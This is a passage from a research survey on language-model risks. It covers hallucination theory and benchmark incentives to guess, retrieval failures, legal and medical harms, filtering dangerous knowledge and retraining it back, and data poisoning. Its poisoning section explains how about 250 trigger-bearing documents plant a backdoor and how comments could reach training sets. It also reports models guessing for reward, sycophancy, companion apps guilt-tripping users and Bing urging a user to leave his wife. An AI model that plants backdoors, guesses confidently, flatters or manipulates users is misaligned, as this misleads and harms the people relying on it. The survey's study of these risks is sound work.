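Models have since improved faster than that estimate suggested. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions as so difficult that only an expert would know the answers. Models have to answer from memory, without searching. When the test came out in November 2025, the highest accuracy was 39%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 63%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). OpenAI does not publish the model's size, but the model is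 very unlikely to have close to a quadrillion parameters. However, expert facts are not always rare in training text, and developers now pay for specialised data, so accuracy may still depend on the number of relevant documents much as it did for BLOOM.

### Errors from perfectly clean text

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that a base model would make errors like this even if every statement in its training text were true.

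Their proof starts from a simpler task. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of true statements and random false ones, and a program has to label each as valid or not. Any language model can do this, by labelling a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above some threshold. If the labels are often wrong, the model must also often generate false statements:

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when labelling − V/E − δ

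V is the number of valid responses and E the number of wrong ones, so V/E is small for a question such as someone's birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would lower its loss.

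Labelling is hard for facts that follow no pattern. Nothing in a stranger's name indicates their birthday, so the model has to guess unless the date was in its training data. The researchers use the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the total number of training examples, to estimate how many questions the model will have to guess.

For example, if 200 of 1,000 birthday statements are each the only one about a person, the singleton rate is 20%. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't mention the person it was about. New questions drawn from the same source as the training statements should therefore be about someone the training data doesn't mention about 20% of the time, and a calibrated base model should get roughly 20% or more of all such new questions wrong.

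This reasoning is only approximate for so small a set. The exact theorem is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate and N is the number of training examples. When N is 1,000, the third term is about 2.4, or 240 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With 100 million statements and the same singleton rate, the limit is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%, minus δ. The researchers also prove that a calibrated model can get down to about the singleton rate, so the limit is close to the best possible.

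The theorem assumes that the correct answers are random and independent of one another, that each fact has only one possible wording, that the training text contains no errors, and that users ask about topics in the same proportions as the text covers them. Real facts often follow some pattern, so a model that has never read about a particular Icelandic novelist can usually guess the country of birth correctly. Real text also contains errors, which raise the model's error rate.

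An earlier version of the result appeared in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version treats anything that belongs to the source of the training documents as a "fact" and has no independent notion of truth. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore counts as hallucinating if it produces a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia.

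In 2025, Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns trained small models on artificial data, varying the share of facts that appeared only once. The models hallucinated more as that share rose. They also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40%, because it made the models less calibrated. This conflicts with developers' practice of removing duplicates, which they do partly to stop models from memorising private text.

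Some errors are unrelated to rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model processes the word in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE", without direct access to its letters. A related model that writes out its reasoning spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer. Models can also fail to use a fact they have learned. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Training text usually mentions such facts in one direction.

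Despite the singleton bound, a finished product need not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would be a very poor model of human writing, because people who write about someone's birthday generally know the date. A base model imitates their writing, so it states dates confidently even when it has not learned them.

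### Why later training does not stop the guessing

Developers could use later training to teach a model to admit ignorance, but they have had limited success, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the usual way of grading. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that admits ignorance has no chance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance and one gives partial credit. Developers who choose between two versions of a model by these scores will tend to pick the one that guesses.

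"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 points by answering, so it should decline. At 95%, it would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer. The paper recommends using this scoring in established benchmarks, because developers can easily ignore a separate test for hallucination.

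Experiments support the idea that rewards affect whether models express uncertainty. In 2025 Linxin Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on math problems could reduce models' refusals to answer unanswerable problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored the refusals. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a model that initially answered 9% of questions correctly, with an average stated confidence of about 60%. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised its accuracy to 17% and its average confidence to about 98%.

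But penalties can also go wrong. When the same paper used log loss or the Brier score, two standard scores for honest confidence, as the only reward, accuracy fell to zero. A model can get a perfect score on either by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting no confidence in it. A modified log score avoided the problem, with 18% accuracy and an average confidence of about 33%. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes another kind of collapse, in training that penalises errors and lets the model abstain. If the model always abstains, all its attempts get the same score, so training has no better attempt to reinforce.

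There are other objections to blaming the tests. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the incentive to guess, but do not separate them by experiment. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) agrees that popular benchmarks reward guessing, but notes that reforming a benchmark changes the training reward only where developers also train on that benchmark. A developer could keep rewarding guesses in its own training data. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, argues that models should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can be useful in programming, where the user can run the code to check whether it works.

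Fine-tuning can cause hallucinations even when it does not reward guessing. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that models hallucinated more as they learned fine-tuning examples containing facts they had not picked up in pretraining. One explanation is that such examples train the model to give answers that are not based on what it learned in pretraining. Preference training can also produce false answers by rewarding agreement with users' mistakes.

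### How often current models guess

The AA-Omniscience test measures guessing directly. Its instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions the model didn't get right. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, not that half of all its answers are false. Artificial Analysis also reports a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

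The table below uses results from October and November 2026. Figures with "about" come from combining the published scores.

| Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
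| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | second-highest | 59% | not published |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

The Gemini and Opus results come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the GPT-6.2 Astra results from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the Fable results from the benchmark's page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

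Fable has the best net score, 67, although it guesses more than half the time when it cannot give the right answer. That score deducts one point for each mistake. If it deducted nine points, as it would at a confidence target of 90%, Argon would score about 30, Carbon about 15 and Fable about −30. Fable may therefore be a poor choice for questions where mistakes can do serious harm, such as those about medicines, although the models might have answered differently had they known about the larger penalty.

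These numbers do not show that Google has cleaner training data than its competitors. Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, with the same pretraining. The tiny model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, among the lowest on the list, though it can hardly have learned more facts than Fable. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reports that the rate fell from 92% for an earlier OpenAI model to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. OpenAI may have changed the pretraining text between the two, but a large fall in guessing with little gain in knowledge fits a change in later training better. The companies do not publish enough about their data or methods to settle the question.

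One prominent ranking has started to penalise guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) bases 10% of its main index on accuracy in this test and 5% on "non-hallucination". If that means 100% minus the hallucination rate, the penalty can outweigh the gain from guessing. A model that answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and declines the rest has a hallucination rate of zero. If it guessed on 100 of the declined questions and got 40 right, its accuracy would rise by 4 points, but its hallucination rate would rise to 13%, and the index would fall by about 0.25 points. If it got 60 right, the index would rise by about 0.15 points. These changes are small, and the other 85% of the index comes from different tests, so a developer could easily gain more by improving its model's programming ability.

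### Whether models can learn truth from text

In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues wrote that models do not learn patterns that reliably determine whether a statement is true, even when trained on entirely correct text. "Birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" use almost the same words, and the older models ELMo and BERT had failed to tell such statements apart. They also suggested that the problem might have a theoretical limit, since the truth of "Obama is US president" depends on the date, which the text may not give.

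Kalai and colleagues give a different reason why models trained on clean text make errors. Their theorem concerns facts that appear too rarely in the training data, not an inability to recognise truth.

Later results make the claim about patterns look too strong. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that large models could estimate fairly well whether their own answers were correct. On a multiple-choice exam, the confidence of GPT-4's base model differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Reinforcement learning increased the difference to about seven points, making the model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy.

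Other researchers have looked for signs of truth in models' internal activity. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on that activity to tell true statements from false ones, and it was 71% to 83% accurate. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that such classifiers failed on sentences containing "not", the same weakness that Weidinger and colleagues had described. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues found that the classifiers failed because the models represented truth along one direction for ordinary statements and along another for negated ones. A classifier that used both directions was 94% accurate on simple statements, including negated ones.

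Models may hold more knowledge than their answers show. In 2025, Gekhman and colleagues compared the knowledge three open models held internally with the knowledge in their answers, and found an average gap of 40%. In some cases, a model internally ranked the right answer above every wrong one but failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

An accuracy of 94% on simple statements is still too low for a doctor to rely on, and the training text was mostly correct about the statements in these experiments. Where the text is consistently wrong, a model has no obvious way to learn anything except what people believe. The 2022 claim is best read as a warning about reliability, and it does not rule out training a model to use the facts it has already learned.

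### What retrieval repairs and what it breaks

Retrieval helps most with rare and recent facts, because a chatbot that finds the right page needs only one copy of a fact, and the page can be newer than its training text. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval made accuracy depend much less on how many training documents mentioned a fact, as long as the search succeeded. The search still did slightly worse on rare facts.

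Retrieval can make a model more likely to guess when the search doesn't find the answer. In a 2024 Google study by Hailey Joren and colleagues, the company's open model Gemma answered 10% of questions incorrectly without any documents, and 66% incorrectly with documents that did not contain enough information to answer. Having relevant documents seems to make a model less likely to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues add that the incentive to guess remains whenever a search is inconclusive, and that searching doesn't help with mistakes such as miscounting letters.

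A retrieved page can also be wrong, and some false pages are deliberate attacks. In May 2024 Google's search summaries recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. That same year, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou gave models altered documents on subjects including drug doses. The models adopted the false information in more than 60% of cases where they had known the right answer. They were less likely to accept a number the further it was from the true one, so they may be more likely to accept a slightly wrong dose than an absurd one.

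Even when a page is correct, the model can misread it or cite it for something it does not say. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries check about 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attributions, were the most common and appeared in 31%, while 20% contained major inaccuracies.

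In a study published in 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries, even though the tools retrieve from curated databases, which should avoid many of the web's errors. Sometimes a tool cited a real case that did not support its claim. This error is harder to spot than an invented case, because a lawyer who only checks that the case exists will miss it. The researchers ran their tests in 2024, and both companies have since updated their products.

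### When a false answer does harm

Most false answers probably do no damage, because the user notices the mistake, has nothing at stake or never acts on the answer.

In 2025 doctors in the United States described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed paranoia and other symptoms of bromide poisoning, and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, it suggested bromide with a note that the context mattered, but gave no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the man may have received a statement that was true of cleaning products but not of diet.

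A model can also have the right information and still fail to help. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Three models from 2024 identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they were given the full scenarios. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would at home. Some users left out important symptoms, and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones. The participants were not ill, so the trial measured poor decisions rather than injuries, but it is a good reason not to infer safety from a model's exam results.

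Legal errors are better documented because courts publish their decisions. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that a public tracker had listed 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Part of the increase may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully. One court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 for citing 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

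When a court catches a lawyer citing fake cases, the lawyer bears most of the consequences, though the other side has wasted time and the lawyer's client may have a weaker case. Sometimes the court misses the mistake. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce case because the order relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order, and the appeals court suspected that the cases came from AI. The order went against the wife and would have stood if she had not appealed.

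## Deliberate misuse, dangerous knowledge and planted text

In a malicious use, someone intends the harm, whereas the lawyers who filed invented cases presumably wanted real ones. Weidinger and colleagues attribute this risk area to that intent. Their main remedy in 2022 was to limit who can use a model and monitor what people do with it.

Deliberate misuse depends on the model's training data as well as the user's intention. A model whose training text contained no relevant biology would give little help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Ezell and colleagues list dual-use information, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, among the causes of incidents that come from training data. They also list poisoned data, which an attacker plants before the model's release, perhaps without ever using the model.

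### Removing dangerous knowledge

In August 2025 two teams reported on whether a developer can keep knowledge of weapons out of a model by deleting text before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. As a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge, they used biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself.

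A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects to build a blocklist. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to the web page for EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*. The strong filter deleted documents containing two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of mid-training documents. A weaker filter sent the flagged mid-training documents to a classifier that distinguishes threat-related biology from ordinary biology, and deleted only 4.96%.

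The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. On threat-related biology, they scored at about chance when the researchers presented each answer separately and compared the probabilities the model gave them. They did somewhat better when the prompt listed all the options, perhaps because the options contain hints. The team had already removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test.

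In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored every document for harmfulness, and the team removed those above a threshold. Accuracy on questions about harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin above chance. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. The team does not report how much text it removed. The unfiltered model also scored only a little above chance, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that scored well on these questions.

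The classifier that did best on test documents written by Claude made the filter worse when the team added it as a second check, probably because real web pages differ from the test documents.

These results seem to conflict with the experiments on toxic text, in which models trained only on clean pages were harder to detoxify or easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that toxicity is a tendency, which a model can show without precise knowledge. A laboratory technique depends on particular facts found in a small share of documents, so deleting those documents can keep a model from learning it.

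Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give some support to this distinction. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, removing individual medical tokens from the training data but keeping the rest of each document. When they then trained the model to refuse medical questions, it refused new ones twice as often as an unfiltered model did. They attribute this to the model only having to detect words it never learned. Removing whole documents worked less well, because the resulting model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

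Token filtering also became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Deleting whole documents instead reduced performance only to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, including on text its developer left out. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. O'Brien and colleagues' models, pretrained on filtered data, resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of threat-related text. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles also did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the rival safeguards.

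In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a run of 10,000 training steps costs only about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much, but argue that suitable text would be harder to get. The harmless stand-in dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

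Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. Further training on the removed sequences restored nearly all the lost performance for at most about $80, excluding any cost of obtaining the data. Many viral sequences are public.

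In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. Once every 50 training steps, they also updated the model on some of the removed documents in the opposite direction from normal training, to make it worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Its general abilities suffered little.

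Even with a twentyfold increase, the retraining takes little compute. By the 6ND formula, training a model of that size on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or roughly half a minute on the chip in the earlier electricity example. But the suppressed model stayed worse than the filtered one at medical questions throughout the retraining. The method may be more useful at larger scales, since its advantage over filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest.

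### When the user supplies the information

Filtering training data does not stop a model from using a dangerous document that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, their filtered models answered well. A chatbot with a search tool might therefore look up what its developer had filtered out, although a person who can find the page could also read it without the chatbot.

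Circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles the model's internal activity on chosen subjects, did make models much worse at using the supplied passages. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages.

The same knowledge is useful to people who develop vaccines, so deleting it makes the model less useful to them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes concentrating such knowledge in a known part of the model during training. The developer could then delete that part from the public version and keep the full version for trusted researchers. This would not protect against dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

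Some companies already filter dangerous knowledge out of their data. In its documentation for the open-weight model it released in August 2025, OpenAI mentions removing hazardous biosecurity text, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the big developers are "incredibly secretive" about such work. O'Brien and colleagues found no developer that said precisely what it had removed, how much it had removed, or how well the filtering had worked.

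### Planted text: a number or a share?

In a January 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Daniel Alber and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, having replaced one million of them (0.001%) with false articles about vaccines. The 2,000 articles cost about $5 to generate, and harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%. In their wider experiments, poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests.

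Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on a model trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, because the dataset is 20 times as large. The estimate assumes that the attacker needs a constant share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of another kind of attack hardly depends on that share.

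Researchers trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and tried to plant a backdoor in them, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

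The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train a 600-million-parameter model, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest model. The table compares the two assumptions.

| Training set | Documents needed if the share must stay at 0.0035% | Documents needed if the number is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 250 |
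| 260 billion tokens | about 5,400 | 250 |
| 5.9 trillion tokens (the Olmo 3 mix) | about 123,000 | 250 |

If an attack's success depends only on the number of planted texts, and not on their share of the training data, collecting more data doesn't protect a model by diluting them. It also gives attackers more places to plant text. The last row extrapolates well beyond the experiment, whose largest dataset was less than a twentieth of the size in that row.

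The training objective may explain why a backdoor might need only a constant number of poisoned documents. The trigger occurs only in those documents, so gibberish follows it 100% of the time, however much other text there is. A false claim about vaccines, however, appears alongside true ones. If a dataset contains 250 false pages and 1,000 accurate ones, 20% of its pages on the subject are false. In a dataset 20 times as large, with 20,000 accurate pages, the same 250 false pages would make up about 1%. Alber and colleagues' assumption may therefore be right for false beliefs, even if it is wrong for triggers.

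Neither study settles whether the damage would survive in a finished chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic safety training, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. In a smaller experiment, where a trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

Developers can also check what a model writes. Alber and colleagues compared medical statements in a model's answers with a database of known relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. This caught 91.9% of harmful content, though their reported accuracy scores imply that about one warning in five was a false alarm. The check works without finding the planted documents, but it needs a reliable database, which few subjects have.

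### From a comment section to a training set

An attacker who posts text on the web cannot be sure that any of it will end up in a model's training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds that comments on other people's web pages would get in. They simulated the comments on saved copies of pages, without posting anything to the live web.

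The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a recent Common Crawl snapshot. In 71.9% of those cases, the planted comment survived the software that extracts a page's text. Filters like those for Olmo 3 then kept 5.5% of the remaining pages. Multiplying these figures gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so getting 250 poisoned documents into a training set would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. The estimate treats every page with a comment section as open to the attacker, so moderation and login requirements would reduce the odds. Text in automated advertising had practically no chance of getting in, because crawlers do not normally capture it.

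Graf and colleagues then trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse. The base models acquired this preference. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while the largest models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, kept less than 15%. Ordinary later training may therefore remove most of the effect when the planted preference is mild.

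Their results also fit the idea that a model's beliefs depend on the share of its training data that supports them. They held the share of poisoned tokens constant, so the larger models were trained on many more of them, yet the effect on the base models stayed roughly the same.

Developers increasingly rewrite web pages with a language model before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and crude repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Rewriting meant to preserve a page's meaning tends to preserve its false statements as well.

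### Propaganda written for chatbots

Some researchers suspect that propagandists already write for AI systems. The best-known case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have few human readers and are awkward to use, so the project suspected that they were meant mainly for crawlers, a practice it called "LLM grooming". This purpose is an inference, since mass-produced pages can also be used to influence search engines.

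In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's own pages. Because a chatbot that cites a page has usually just looked it up, those links are good evidence of retrieval, but not that the network changed what any model learned in training.

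| | Text absorbed in training | Text retrieved during use |
|---|---|---|
| When it can take effect | When the developer trains another model | As soon as the search tool finds the page |
| Main obstacles | Duplicate removal, quality filters, competing text, later training | Search ranking and the product's choice of sources |
| How to test for it | Ask with search switched off | Compare answers with search on and off |
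| Remedy | Clean the data and retrain | Block the source or rank it lower |

Maxim Alyukov and colleagues doubted that grooming had much effect. In the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025, they reported that four chatbots repeated false claims in only 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%. The references tended to appear on topics that reliable outlets had barely covered, which the researchers call data voids. If a search finds only one page about an invented event, the chatbot may cite that page whether or not its author wrote it to influence chatbots.

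The two percentages are not directly comparable. NewsGuard tested only claims that the network had spread, and some of its prompts imitated people who wanted to spread them further. Its 33% is therefore weak evidence of what a typical user sees. Alyukov and colleagues used a small set of questions, so their 5% is also uncertain.

Both audits tested finished products, so neither can show whether the network has affected training. One obstacle to such an effect is that the network's sites largely repeat one another, so removing near-copies from training data would probably delete many of their pages. For now, the case for harm through retrieval is much stronger, and a company can respond immediately by blocking the sites.

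### Fraud and mass persuasion

Fraud needs very little special knowledge. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent 101 volunteers phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link. Some of the emails came from a language model that researched each recipient online and wrote a message to suit them. About 54% of recipients clicked, the same as for emails by human experts, while generic messages got 12%. A developer couldn't remove the skills involved by removing a particular set of fraud documents from the training data.

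A model's fluency can matter more for misuse than any particular fact it has learned. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies under false identities. Some apparently could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it.

In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues cited a prediction that hiring people would remain cheaper than using language models to produce disinformation. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with Russian links that had started using OpenAI's GPT-3. After adopting the model, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey respondents found them about as persuasive as its earlier ones.

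Later training can make a model's arguments more persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue increased persuasiveness by up to 27%. Tailoring messages to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

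Companies that run their own models can watch for an account that produces thousands of similar messages and close that account. Once a model's parameters are public, they can't do this for copies that other people run. Even with monitoring, a single request may reveal little about the user's intent, because a polite email asking a customer to update their payment details reads the same whether a bank or a thief sends it.

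## Harms from how people relate to chatbots

A conversation with a chatbot can hurt people even when nobody intends harm. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues traced this risk area to the dialogue format, since people may trust a machine that answers like a person the way they would trust a person. They classified one risk in this area, stereotyped personas, as observed and three as anticipated: overreliance, disclosure of private information and influence over users' decisions.

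### What researchers have observed since 2022

Researchers have now documented all three anticipated risks, though some of the evidence is much better than the rest.

People commonly attribute human traits to machines, a habit called anthropomorphism. In June 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported in 2024 that 67% of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience. Those who used it more often were more likely to think so.

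Whether human-like wording makes people accept wrong answers is less clear. In a 2024 trial by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a simulated AI search engine. When its answers began with "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that may have been due to chance. Weidinger and colleagues had suggested filtering out a chatbot's references to itself, which would remove "I'm not sure, but", the more useful phrase.

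The evidence on disclosure is stronger. Weidinger and colleagues cited a study in which people told a human-like chatbot more than a machine-like one. They added that people may also confide in a chatbot because they know it is a machine and do not fear its judgement. In 2025 Xiao Zhan and colleagues randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots, some of which had hidden instructions to collect personal information. Those chatbots collected significantly more of it than the ordinary ones. The most effective were sociable and sympathetic, and users saw little risk in talking to them. The researchers changed only the instructions given to ordinary models, so the harm came from deployment.

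People also reveal private information by accident. In the summer of 2025, Google's search results included ChatGPT conversations, some of them about mental health, because users had shared links to them and ticked a box that let search engines find them. OpenAI then removed the option.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied how companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, influence users' decisions to end a conversation. When users of six popular apps said goodbye, more than a third of the replies tried to keep them talking, for example by making them feel guilty. In experiments with American adults, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many further messages. One app, designed for wellbeing, never used these tactics, so training on human text does not inevitably produce them.

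### Feelings in the pretraining text

People write most pretraining text, including first-person accounts of what they feel. A model that predicts such writing well can also produce it. When Lemoine asked LaMDA what gave it joy, its answer included spending time with friends and family. LaMDA had no friends or family, but the answer is a good prediction of what a person would write.

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose during a long conversation that it loved him, and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft then limited users to five questions per conversation, which changed the product but not the training text.

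Pretraining may also teach a model to agree with people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) note that people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting each other. They suggest that a model may therefore learn warmth and agreement together.

Some evidence suggests that base models tend to agree with users. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) gave three base models short biographies of users with stated opinions, then asked which of two positions was right. The models took the user's side about 72% of the time. Since a base model continues a document, it may have been predicting what the biography's writer would say next.

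Retraining a model without first-person talk of feelings would provide stronger evidence. But this would mean removing much of the text in novels, letters and forums, and a model trained without it would probably respond badly to someone in distress.

### Fine-tuning a model to be warm

A chatbot learns its usual manner from fine-tuning examples. For an example in which a user says they are lonely, the developer might write a reply that offers practical suggestions, or one that begins "I'm so glad you told me". Training on the second style can make the model less accurate, even if the examples contain no false facts.

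For the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher collected 1,617 real chatbot conversations containing 3,667 pairs of messages. They had a model rewrite each reply to be warmer while keeping its content, then used the rewritten conversations to fine-tune five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o. Before and after fine-tuning, they tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

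| What the user's message contained | Rise in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 percentage points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a wrong belief about the answer | 11 points |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The average effect on plain questions is smaller than the abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points suggests. But 3,667 examples is very little data compared with the 2.1 million in the fine-tuning set in *Alignment Pretraining*.

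To check whether fine-tuning alone caused the extra errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates rose by at most 3 percentage points and sometimes fell. Except for one small model, the warm models scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the increase in errors.

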